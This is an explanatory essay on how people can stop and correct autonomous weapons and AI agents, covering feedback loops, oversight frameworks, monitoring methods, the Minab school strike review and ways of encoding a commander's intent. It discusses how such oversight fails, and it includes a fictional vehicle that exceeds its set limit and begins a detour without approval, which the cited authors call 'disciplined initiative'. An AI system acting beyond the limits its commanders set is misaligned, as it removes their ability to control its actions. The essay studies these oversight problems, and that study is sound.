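# Feedback loops and the human ability to stop autonomous military systems

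## What it takes to stop an autonomous military system

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Public debate about these weapons, often called "killer robots", mostly concerns whether a machine should choose whom to attack, but a more practical question is what it takes to stop one after launch. This usually involves a commander, who authorises the system's use and is responsible for it, and an operator, who watches and directs it while it runs. Either may hold a stop control, which can be as simple as a button that sends a radio message.

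*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that the person using an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. A person operating a drone remotely can pick the target and fire, so they can hold fire if they have doubts. An autonomous weapon selects its target after a person has launched it. To stop the strike, a person has to be told which target the weapon selected and then send an objection back to it.

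### Weapons, decision support and AI agents

Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is an autonomous weapon. According to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, it detects and destroys incoming Russian drones in mid-air without needing human approval for each intercept. The article also describes Avengers, decision-support software that sorts information and proposes targets while people decide. Avengers works inside Delta, Ukraine's command-and-control system, analysing drone and camera feeds, and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. It does not fire weapons; people check the targets and allot the munitions. But 12,000 a week is more than one a minute, and the article raises the question of when such checking becomes a fiction. Switching Avengers off would not cancel attacks that people had already ordered on its advice.

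An AI agent is software that interprets a goal, makes a plan and carries it out with tools over many steps. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, is a civilian example. A user describes a fault in a program, and the software searches the files, edits the code, runs tests and tries again if they fail. A military agent might receive the goal of finding missile launchers, then task drones, read their images and pass targets to weapons. Stopping such an agent can take more than halting its own program, because other machines may still be carrying out orders it has already given.

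A military system can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, object to calling such a system autonomous as a whole. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate four functions of a weapon: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Some precision-guided munitions move and trigger on their own, but a person does the targeting. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun uses motion detectors to find targets but has no autonomy in the other three functions. A stop order must reach the trigger to prevent a strike, and must also reach the navigation function to bring a drone home.

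Three phrases describe the human's role. A human *in the loop* must approve each attack. A human *on the loop* can veto an attack, which otherwise goes ahead. A human *out of the loop* can do neither once the system is launched. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons, calls on-the-loop systems "operator-supervised". Under its definition, operators must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

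Having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee careful thought either. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to the international talks on these weapons as arguing that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises little or no judgment.

### Feedback and feedforward

A room thermostat shows how control by results works. Someone sets it to 20 °C. It measures 18 °C, switches the heating on to close the two-degree gap, and switches it off when the gap is closed. Engineers write the gap as *e* = *r* − *y*, where *r* is the wanted value, *y* is the measured value and *e* is the error on which the controller acts. The measurement that comes back is called feedback. It lets the thermostat work without any information about why the room is cold, since an open window and a weak boiler produce the same signal. But the thermostat can respond only after the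 room has become cold. Delay also causes errors. If the radiators stay hot for ten minutes after the heating goes off, the room overshoots 20 °C even though the command to stop was correct.

Feedforward acts earlier than feedback. A heating controller with an outdoor sensor can turn up the boiler when the temperature outside drops, before anyone indoors feels it. This works if the installer has correctly estimated how outside cold affects the room. The outdoor sensor can't detect an open window, so a careful designer uses feedforward and feedback together.

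In military systems, feedback is information about what a system did and what happened next, sent back to whoever can change its orders. Feedforward is guidance given to a system before it acts, such as the search area, the description of a valid target and the rules of engagement (orders on when, where and against whom force may be used). Feedforward also includes guidance revised based on earlier results.

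In the US Marine Corps' doctrine manual *Command and Control* (MCDP 6), command is the authority a commander sends down, and control is the "feedback about the effects of the action taken" that comes back up. On the traditional view, both flow downward. Under the manual's definition, a commander who issues orders but hears nothing back has no control. The manual describes feedback as the difference between the goals and the situation as it exists, much as a thermostat responds to the difference between the set temperature and the room's. The manual's notes credit this idea to *Cybernetics* by the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

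The manual also covers feedforward, though not under that name. It treats training, rehearsed drills and a clear statement of the commander's intent as control established in advance. The Marine Corps counts revised guidance from a superior as feedback to the commander who receives it, although the same guidance is feedforward for the weapon it eventually reaches.

The comparison with a thermostat is limited because an enemy, unlike a radiator, can hide and send out decoys. The Marine Corps calls it a delusion to think that commanders can control war with any precision, and it recommends a looser influence that leaves room for subordinates' initiative. That advice assumes the subordinates are people. Annett and Giordano argue that present AI systems cannot accurately interpret intent or weigh the moral consequences of what they do. A platoon that reaches a hill and finds something other than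 what it was sent for will probably report it by radio, but a munition will do so only if its designers gave it a sensor that can detect the difference and a message to send.

### When a stop control is useful

The claim to be tested is that a stop control is useful only if the operator knows when to use it and the system then stops in time. The operator may not know when to stop the system, may know but fail to act, or may act too late for the system to stop in time. The system may also fail to respond quickly enough, or at all.

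The fictional battle that opens the Marine Corps manual shows the middle step failing. A lieutenant is about to attack a hill after a preparatory bombardment scheduled for 15:30. About 20 minutes before the bombardment, she reports that the hill is deserted and the bombardment is unnecessary. Her report is correct and early, and the communications link works. Her company replies that the bombardment will start on schedule because a change would upset the battalion's timetable, and the guns shell the empty hill for five minutes.

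Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reach much the same breakdown from theory. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Sensing can fail because a measurement is distorted or lags behind events, decision-making because of paralysis or rigidity, and intervention because the action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Annett and Giordano likewise want every anomaly to produce a signal that a human can recognise early enough to respond before the consequences occur. These conceptual arguments make the claim plausible, but they include no measurements of how often each step fails in practice.

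One objection to the claim comes from *expiring authorisation*, permission to act that lapses unless a human renews it. A weapon under such a rule stops even when nobody has noticed a fault, so it seems the human need not know anything. I think this only partly defeats the claim.

A rule that permission expires unless someone renews it is valuable because the system then stops by default, even when nobody knows of a problem. But whoever renews the permission still needs grounds for refusing, or they will renew it out of habit. The software must also stop the system when the permission expires.

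Good design and testing reduce how often anyone needs to stop an autonomous weapon, but they don't remove the need for a stop control. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish indirect control, which is trust in how a system performs, from direct control, such as an operator's power to override it. They find that US policy relies on design and testing but returns to direct control when a weapon cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended. The weapon should then end the engagement or ask for human input.

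The objection about speed is harder to answer. The Cipher Brief argues that during a mass drone attack, requiring a human to approve every intercept can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second. The Marine Corps manual acknowledges that only computers can control some things quickly enough, such as a guided missile in flight. If no person can intervene during an attack, people have to exercise control through decisions they make before it or between attacks.

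### Three loops and three kinds of stop

A stop order can end an engagement, a mission or the operation of the whole system. Each of these three belongs to a feedback loop with its own speed and results, and usually its own decision-maker.

| Loop | Typical time | Results that come back | Who usually decides | What "stop" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Seconds to minutes | Live video, the weapon's position and status, the target it has selected | Operator | Abort the attack |
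| Mission | Hours to days | Battle damage assessment: the check, after an attack, of what the weapon hit and with what effect | Commander | Recall the mission |
| Service life | Weeks to years | Test data and after-action reports: units' accounts of operations, written so that others can change orders and training | The armed service or ministry | Withdraw the system |

Confusing these stops is dangerous. An abort ends one attack but may leave the munition in the air, able to select another target a minute later. A recall sends the remaining weapons into a *safe state*, the condition a system is designed to enter when it is stopped or loses contact, such as holding fire or flying home. A recall cannot stop a weapon past its *point of no return*, the last moment at which a stop order can still prevent the effect. Withdrawal keeps a faulty model out of future missions, but someone still has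 to recall the weapons already flying with it.

A *correction* is an order that changes a running system's task or limits without ending the mission. For example, a commander might shrink the search area or exclude a type of vehicle.

The slower loops can reveal faults that are hard to see in the fast one. An operator may take one mistaken dive for bad luck, but a commander with three damage assessments may see a pattern, and a service with a year of reports may find that the weapon's sensor fails in snow. Chin and colleagues also argue that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A commander who cannot halt a munition in its final dive may still recall the others. This keeps the mission from getting worse but does not protect the people under the first munition.

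### An invented mission with 12 munitions

In a hypothetical case, one commander and one operator send 12 loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target and then dive on it) to spend 40 minutes searching a 10 by 10 km area for missile launchers. Before launch, the commander fixes the boundaries, the time limit and the description of a launcher, but does not know how many launchers are in the area or what else there might resemble one.

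If the area is divided evenly, each munition has about 8.3 square km to search. If all 12 stay up for the full 40 minutes, one person has eight hours of flight to supervise. An operator who watches one video feed at a time can watch each munition for a total of 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and at any moment 11 are flying unwatched. A damage assessment that takes an hour would come too late for this mission, though it could help with the next launch.

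These munitions count as autonomous because the commander chose a type of target and let the software choose individual vehicles. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. If the commander had spotted one column of launchers and sent the munitions after only that column, they could have counted as semi-autonomous under the US definition.

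The international talks in Geneva make a similar distinction. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that 128 states agreed in September 2026 on a non-binding text that includes a definition. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek press report, says the definition covers one weapon or several working together, so it can include the group of 12 as well as each munition. The chair told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that limiting a system to a category of targets does not exclude it if the system itself chooses within that category. Those remarks come from an automatic transcript that the United Nations publishes but does not treat as an official record.

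The operator's role depends on how the commander sets up the mission. Jamming the radio link prevents an attack if the operator must approve every dive. If the operator can only veto, jamming lets every attack proceed and moves the operator from "on the loop" to "out of the loop" in mid-flight, unless the munitions are built to hold fire when they lose contact.

Suppose that nine minutes into a 40-minute mission, one munition dives on a vehicle, and a neighbouring munition's camera shows the wreck of a mobile crane. That picture is the only evidence of the mistake so far, and the operator may not be watching that feed. Another munition has already begun its dive on a similar vehicle, and the operator may try to abort that attack. The commander may recall the ten munitions still searching, or correct their target description. Later, the armed service may withdraw the model until engineers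 learn why its software mistook a crane for a launcher.

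## How results get back to the commander

In the invented mission, only one video feed shows the wrecked crane. Several people handle a result like this before it reaches the commander or the armed service, and each adds delay and leaves something out.

### From the munition to parliament

During the mission, the munitions send video, position and status to the operator by radio, usually within seconds. A munition sends nothing after it strikes because the impact destroys its camera, so its last image shows the vehicle before the explosion. A status message such as "target engaged" confirms that the munition dived, but not that it dived on a launcher. According to *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024), most weapons are fire-and-forget systems with no feedback loop after launch.

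Intelligence analysts then carry out the battle damage assessment. Citing anonymous sources, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* describes three stages of it in the US armed forces. The first two answer basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to judge what happened and how it affected the wider mission. After one strike in 2026, the first two stages were complete within a week, soon enough to change the next week of a campaign. But a strike can pass the basic check even if planners chose the wrong building, as long as the missile hit the building they chose.

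The unit's after-action report draws on the damage assessment, so it can't be complete until the assessment is. Dutch forces file an after-action report each time they use a weapon and send it through the military police to the public prosecutor, so it reaches someone outside the unit. But the unit still writes the report, which reduces hours of video to what its authors thought worth recording.

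When a mission ends, the Dutch government evaluates it for parliament and publishes the result online. The evaluation mentions the rules of engagement and how many times the forces used their weapons, but parliament can't tell from that count which uses were mistakes. A second review follows five years later if the government asks for one.

Even long formal reviews can leave out a great deal of information. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Associated Press obtained the Army's review nine months later, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). More than 50 of its nearly 400 pages are entirely blacked out, and the rest contains little about what the Army should do differently. The review's conclusion that the Army made "every effort" to prevent casualties conflicts with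 sworn statements by some soldiers in the same document.

### Verdiesen's oversight framework

Ilse Verdiesen, who wrote her thesis at Delft University of Technology with support from the Royal Netherlands Army, arranges these instruments in a grid called the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework. The technical layer covers the weapon, the human-machine layer covers the people who use it, and the governance layer covers the institutions that supervise those people. Verdiesen calls the second layer "socio-technical". Each layer has separate cells for before, during and after the weapon's deployment. The Dutch instruments fill the nine cells as follows.

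| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process | Post-mission review |
| Human-machine | Rules of engagement, command relationships, area of responsibility | Forward air controller | After-action report |
| Technical | Weapon control status | Guidance loop of a guided missile (none for fire-and-forget weapons) | Battle damage assessment |

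The mandate describes the mission's tasks but doesn't specifically cover the use of weapons. The weapon control status sets the level of control over a particular weapon. The targeting process is a planning cycle that starts with the commander's intent, continues with the choice of targets, weapons and forces, and ends with the attack and an assessment. A forward air controller directs air strikes and can control weapon release more or less tightly.

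Guidance runs down the first column, where the mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which in turn limit the options for weapon control status. Results run up the last column, from damage assessments to after-action reports, which should then feed the post-mission review. These results can change something only if they return to the first column. Verdiesen finds that this happens more often in the lower layers, where the armed forces control both ends of the loop and can, for instance, adjust the rules of engagement after reading after-action reports.

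At the top level, the post-mission review often does not inform the next mandate. She suggests that this is because the UN or NATO drafts the mandate while the review is national, and it is difficult to write one country's lessons into a document that many countries must agree on. A Dutch commander could therefore tighten the description of a launcher after the crane strike, yet the next mission might start from the same mandate.

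Verdiesen identifies two further gaps, both during deployment. No independent institution oversees the weapon while it is in use. The grid lists the targeting process in that cell, but the armed forces run that process and nobody outside them monitors it. Military courts can hold personnel to account only afterwards, and without independent monitoring, a later review has no good way to confirm the unit's version of events.

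The other gap is that nobody has continuing control over the specific actions of a fully autonomous weapon. People set its goal and limits, and the weapon chooses the means. This finding is partly true by definition, because Verdiesen uses a definition of "fully autonomous" from Dutch advisory bodies under which no human can stop an attack after launch. The US definition of an autonomous weapon is wider and includes weapons that an operator can override. Verdiesen leaves open how effectively an operator could supervise partly autonomous weapons, given their speed and complexity. She also considers existing instruments sufficient to limit where, for how long and with which weapons a force operates.

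Verdiesen's framework describes where results should go, but she has not measured how often they get there. She refined it in talks with academic, military and industry experts, and writes that it still needs validation in a structured study. Other countries may also fill in the nine cells differently.

### The Glass Box

To address the two gaps during deployment, Verdiesen adapts the Glass Box, a 2019 method by Aler Tubella and colleagues for monitoring opaque software. Despite the name, it treats the software as a black box and checks only its inputs and outputs. Verdiesen chooses this approach mainly because manufacturers often keep their code secret and the people who have to follow the monitoring may not have the training to understand the code. A method that ignores the code also works for many different systems.

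The work starts before deployment with what Verdiesen calls interpretation. The people involved, ideally including operators and lawyers, turn a broad value into norms and then into testable requirements. For a drone, the value of lawfulness might lead to the norm of obeying flight rules, and then to a maximum height and a ban on flying near airports. Meeting a requirement "counts as" meeting the norm above it only in that context, so a new area or purpose requires new norms. Some requirements apply to people, who may have to complete a safety check before the flight or review the drone's data after it.

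Observation takes place during deployment. Each requirement has at least one test, which may be a yes-or-no check or a statistical analysis. Software can flag a drone that leaves its planned route, while other checks need a person. Thorough checks can delay operations, so Verdiesen allows for running less crucial ones at random intervals. The tests either confirm that the drone and its operators met every requirement or provide evidence of a particular violation. In the review that follows, a forum (a body entitled to demand an explanation and impose consequences) questions those responsible.

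For the 12 loitering munitions, the requirements might be to stay inside the 10 by 10 km area, to stop searching after 40 minutes and to dive only on missile launchers. A position log and a clock are enough to test the first two. The third is harder to test because a position log doesn't show what kind of vehicle was at the point of impact. If the test relies on the munition's own label, the crane counts as a launcher and the strike passes. Another camera or a person therefore has to check the vehicle. Even then, the test would show only that the munition broke the rule, and engineers would still have to find out why before deciding whether to retrain the software.

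The method also depends on the reviewers' findings reaching the people who write the next set of requirements. Verdiesen (2022), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework to Ensure Accountability over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, left this link to future work. In her 2024 thesis, she still describes it as a gap. She borrows a checklist for feedback systems from development agencies, covering purpose, people, process, tools and environment, and leaves testing the resulting loop to further research.

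### When a system reports on its own strikes

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that commanders can end up inferring the effects of their attacks, because reports of those effects come through the same data systems that informed the decision to attack. A system that labels a crane as a launcher before the strike may well do so again afterwards. Without continual checks against conditions on the ground, the essay argues, the loop reinforces its own assumptions and spreads errors. The essay is conceptual and offers no measured case, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce with the thermostat.

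Suppose the thermostat's thermometer reads two degrees too high. With the dial at 20 °C, the heating stops when the room reaches 18 °C, because the thermometer then reads 20. The display matches the dial, even though the room is two degrees colder. A single reading from a different thermometer would reveal the error, but more frequent readings from the same one would not.

A munition's software might mistake a crane for a launcher, then examine video of the wreck from a nearby munition and report that a launcher was destroyed. The commander would receive feedback that is prompt and detailed but wrong. The strike may be counted as a success and encourage another launch.

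An independent observer helps because they make different mistakes. If one check misses a fifth of wrong strikes, and a second, independent check also misses a fifth, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or one in 25. If the second check runs the same software on the same pictures, it misses the same strikes and the figure stays at one in five. Most real checks fall between these two cases. For example, two analysts who never speak to each other will still share a mistake if both rely on the same outdated map.

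### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, later identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. The attack shows how a result becomes known inside and outside an armed force, and how long that can take. It was not an attack by an autonomous weapon, because people had chosen and approved the targets.

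The fullest account of the causes comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cites more than two dozen current and former officials. According to The Free Press Journal's account of it, *Minab School Strike*, the main US targeting database listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the military compound by about 2017, and a football field a year later. In 2019 a US analyst recorded changes at the site in a separate system. That system was not connected to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Anyone who checked the strike only against the main database would have confirmed a hit on a military site.

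Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Within a week, the first two stages of the damage assessment also indicated US responsibility. According to an unnamed official cited in Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), by 11 March a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault and the military had opened a formal investigation. In April, the investigating officer submitted a report to US Central Command, which runs the campaign. On 19 May, the head of the command told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

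The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that in mid-October, Pentagon officials were planning to hold back the report on the school strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Officially, the inquiry was still under way. By comparison, after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained the operation in less than a month.

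An armed force can learn privately even when it delays publishing its findings. But Cohen's sources say that Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved in the strike, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. They also say that nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment by early July. A US official disputes that this was a failure, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the later delay came from the need to trace mistakes that went back years.

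Another explanation, from one of the sources, is that Pentagon leaders didn't want a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his post. Whether or not the source is right, analysts who expect punishment for bad news have an incentive to report less of it.

Cuts had also left fewer staff to look for such errors. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025, although every top commander he polled wanted to keep it intact. By August 2026 the department was considering restoring part of it. A former official told the Associated Press that the cuts had halted work on updating the lists of schools,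 hospitals and other sites that US forces must not strike. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

Independent weapons analysts identified a Tomahawk from fragments at the site. This mattered because the US administration had at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) combines satellite images, video and interviews to describe the attack. But reporters and researchers couldn't visit the site, Iran had shut down the internet, and families feared retribution for speaking. Four months after the strike, the Associated Press still couldn't establish how many munitions had hit the school. Outsiders could identify the dead and the weapon, but only officials could reveal the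 2019 note, which was in a US computer system.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having achieved nothing for human rights. Trump had said in June that he didn't think the US had carried out the attack.

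Arab News reported in mid-September that the US had not said whether it used AI in the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had confirmed that his forces used AI tools in the campaign and said that humans would always make the final decisions. Bloomberg later reported, citing officials familiar with the inquiry, that some staff relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines more than 150 sources of data, and expected it to detect outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News also notes that nothing indicates that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

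This is in some tension with an earlier account. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings about outdated intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency". If so, people overrode the software's warnings, which is a different failure from staff wrongly expecting a warning that never came. The two accounts may concern different systems, and the public can't tell while the Pentagon withholds its report.

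Palantir has since given Maven functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. They may well catch contradictions within the data, but they couldn't have found the 2019 note unless someone had connected Maven to the system that held it.

### How many strikes reviewers must check

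The Minab strike attracted attention because it killed so many children in one place. A missile that destroys an empty warehouse instead of a command post may go unnoticed. If analysts examine only the strikes that make the news, they will miss less visible errors, including those that show a pattern. The alternative is to check a random sample of strikes, which needs to be larger if errors are rare.

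Let *p* be the share of strikes that are wrong and *n* the number that reviewers check. The chance that one randomly chosen strike is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one wrong strike is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must fall to 0.05 or less, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

If 10% of strikes are wrong, the formula gives 28.4, so reviewers must check 29 strikes. If 1% are wrong, it gives 298.1, so they must check 299. For small error rates, dividing three by *p* gives nearly the same answer.

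The invented mission has only 12 munitions. If all 12 attacked and each had a 10% chance of a wrong strike, there would still be a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that every strike was correct. A commander who sees 12 good results has therefore learned little about whether the weapon is wrong one time in ten, and almost nothing about whether it is wrong one time in a hundred.

A large campaign provides enough strikes but creates a backlog of reviews. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If ten of exactly 1,000 strikes had been wrong, reviewers would have had to check 258 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. (The number is below 299 because each sound strike they rule out shrinks the remaining pool.) At one hour per strike, one analyst working 40 hours a week would need more than six weeks.

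These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every wrong strike they examine. If they recognise only half, perhaps because they use the same database as the planners, the share of strikes they identify as wrong falls from 10% to 5%, or from 1% to 0.5%. They would then have to check 59 strikes instead of 29, or 598 instead of 299. No sample is large enough if a shared error hides every wrong strike from them.

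## How revised guidance goes forward to the system

After the commander learns of a bad result, the munitions keep flying under their old orders until new ones arrive in a form their software can apply. Human subordinates can work from less detailed orders. Many Western armed forces practise *mission command*, in which a commander states an operation's purpose, method and desired result, and subordinates work out the details. Soldiers call this statement the commander's intent.

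### Turning intent into limits

For the invented mission, the intent might be: "Destroy the missile launchers before they fire on the city tonight, and don't harm the people who live nearby." The munitions' software can't apply that sentence, so the commander's staff have to rewrite it as conditions the software can check by comparing a position with a boundary, the time with a deadline and a camera image with a description. The values below are invented.

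| Part of the intent | Limit in the software | A case the limit misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search where the launchers are hiding | Attack only inside the 10 by 10 km area | A launcher beside an inhabited farmhouse |
| Deal with tonight's threat | No attack after minute 40 | A ceasefire at minute 20 |
| Attack only launchers | At least a 90% match with the description | A crane that looks like a launcher |
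| Obey the rules of engagement | No attack within 500 m of the village or the clinic | A family sheltering in a barn |
| Ask when in doubt | For a match of 70–90%, ask the operator, and hold fire if no answer comes within 20 seconds | A 95% match that is wrong |

The last limit is the weakest, because the munition requests help only when its own software reports low confidence. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, notes that a sensor can report 95% confidence in an enemy truck when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs, or classify every vehicle in fog as a truck. A commander can add a condition that doesn't depend on recognition, such as requiring the group to check with the operator before every second attack. After the first munition hit the crane, that rule would have required a check with the operator before the next dive.

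The table has no row for the words "before they fire on the city". If the crews had already abandoned their launchers, the attack would serve little purpose, but the limits would not change.

### A revision at minute 15

Suppose no munition has attacked by minute 15, when the commander hears that civilians are moving along a road in the north-east quarter of the area. The commander's intent is unchanged, but the original limits no longer fit it. A revised order closes the north-east quarter, 25 of the 100 square km, and brings the deadline forward from minute 40 to minute 25. Each dive elsewhere now needs the operator's approval.

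The description of a launcher stays the same. The order should state that too, because otherwise the software has to treat a missing line as either unchanged or cancelled.

### Orders for a system out of contact

Sending a revision to a system requires a working link, which an enemy can jam. For systems that people cannot reach, Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an *advance control directive*. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would prepare the military version with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts, and sign it before launch. They would first rehearse the mission at a speed people can follow, slowing down a cyber defence that reacts faster than people can think and speeding up a mostly uneventful undersea patrol.

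The directive would describe the system and the terrain and weather it can cope with. It would set out the authorised missions, the legal rules, the commander's goals and tolerance of risk, and who is responsible for which functions. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records needed for a later review. When out of contact, the system would compare its surroundings with the directive's scenarios. If one scenario required holding fire when people on foot were within 500 m, and the munitions' sensors could detect people, the munitions would hold fire near the column on the road even with the link jammed.

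The directive is no help if nobody thought of that scenario. Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has a poor record here. Much evidence suggests that care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and the conversations behind the form rarely cover what actually happens. She answers that designers can restrict a machine to functions for which planning does work, and that the machine won't alter its assigned task. The restriction is the more convincing point, because a munition that never alters its task will also carry out a bad directive.

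Devitt's scheme also does not provide for revising the guidance at minute 15. The system transfers its records when contact returns, and planners use them to write the directive for the next operation.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) take up Devitt's phrase but give the machine more discretion. They want a commander to state the intent and leave the method to the software, much as commanders do with human subordinates under mission command. They argue against "meaningful human control", a common phrase for the requirement that people do more than press a button when a weapon uses force. They think such control relies on close supervision, which an enemy can break by jamming the link, and sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy attractive.

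One example is a fictional driverless vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander picks a partly covered route, puts concealment ahead of speed, and orders the vehicle to send a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle repeats back the mission and its limits. When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey time, and informs the commander. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle starts the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when it is already under way.

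Hepworth and colleagues count this as "disciplined initiative", independent action that serves the commander's intent. It was probably the right choice for the casualty, since waiting could have been fatal. The vehicle was allowed to exceed its limit when the link failed, whereas an expiring authorisation would have restricted it further. The vehicle's rule would be dangerous in a munition, which may hit the people on the road if it goes ahead, though it may lose a target if it waits. The commander therefore has to decide before launch how a lost link affects each limit.

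The story can't show that machines can work this way, because the vehicle's behaviour is invented. Yet Hepworth and colleagues rely partly on it to revise a 2020 assessment of whether a machine can work from a commander's intent, changing the answer from "yes and no" to "yes". They also concede that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's side of a shared understanding.

### Intent as constraints and weights

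In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) worry more about machine initiative. A system that does something nobody programmed or anticipated can exceed the commander's intent, which they call "insubordination by algorithm". Their remedy is "synthesized command and control", in which engineers build the intent into the software from the start.

*Synthesized Command & Control*, a 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, argues that by the time software asks a human to approve a strike, it may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. An operator who approves a munition's dive, for example, doesn't see the vehicles that the munitions passed over. The article says that requiring approval for every earlier step would be too slow, so it proposes writing constraints and weights into the system to let human choices shape those steps as well as the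 strike itself.

The scheme treats a system's behaviour as a mixture of slow and fast components, like the low and high notes in a piece of music. Slow components reflect things that seldom change, such as the commander's intent and policy. Fast ones are reactions to local conditions. *A*(*f*) is the system's activity at frequency *f*, *W*(*f*) is the weight that engineers give to that frequency, and *S*(*f*) is the behaviour that results. If applying the weight means multiplying by it, then

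*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*).

A weight of 1 leaves a reaction unchanged, and a weight of 0.2 cuts it to a fifth. The article's symbols are inconsistent, since the caption to its diagram uses *S*(*f*) for the supervisory constraints. The article reports no tests.

A larger problem is that a target's value can outweigh the risk to civilians. Suppose the software scores each possible attack by taking the target's value and subtracting 10 if civilians may be near. It will reject a launcher worth 8 but attack one worth 12, whereas a constraint would rule out both. The proposal includes both weights and constraints but doesn't explain which rules should be which. The rule closing the north-east quarter would have to be a constraint.

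A system that damps fast reactions to keep the mission steady could also damp its response to civilians arriving on the road. The weighting can amplify fast reactions instead when the context calls for it, but only if the designers anticipated that context. Built-in intent is therefore most useful for the many small choices that no human has time to review, and less useful when a new fact makes the old limits wrong. Annett and Giordano themselves wrote in 2025 that commanders are valuable partly because they can adjust the pace of decisions and actions, and doing that mid-mission requires a live order.

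### Control before launch

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Ethics and Information Technology* that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can override it after launch. He borrows a distinction between the policy loop, in which people define the rules, and the firing loop, in which the weapon applies them. He thinks people only need to be in the policy loop.

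Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The commander can also require matching readings from several sensors before an attack, or load a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must not strike. Each limit rules out some outcomes, and if the commander can reasonably foresee the rest, the weapon is carrying out a human decision.

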